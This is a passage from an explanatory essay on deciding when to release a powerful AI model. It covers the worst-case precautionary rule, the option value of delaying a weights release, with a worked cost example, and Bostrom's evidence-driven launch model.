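Some people would rather not rely on probabilities, and one precautionary rule that avoids them is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of releasing a model is extinction and the worst outcome of a delay is losing half a year of benefits, the rule favours the delay, however unlikely extinction is. But it would favour another delay six months later, and another after that. The case for delay also depends on waiting being safe. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret or military programmes, or letting chips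 and algorithms improve so much that progress is explosive when the pause ends. If both releasing and delaying could lead to catastrophe, anyone applying the rule has to ask how likely each catastrophe is.

A more flexible approach is to give up some benefits in order to decide later. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or keep the model on its own servers for a year first, which would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. If the model turns out to be dangerous, publishing the weights would cause $500 billion of damage, and the developer could prevent $400 billion of that by withdrawing a model it still controls. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 / 400, or 0.5%. The developer still has to estimate that chance, but only roughly, and it will know more by the end of the year.

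In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan apply similar reasoning to governments. They warn that slowing AI could deprive society of new medicines and cheap robotic labour, and they aren't sure that a slowdown will be necessary. They therefore recommend steps that would make a slowdown possible but do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

Bostrom also prefers to let evidence determine the launch date rather than fix it in advance. In one version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In most cases, this means a short delay once the system exists, because researchers can then study it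 directly and quickly make it safer. But the tests are worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.
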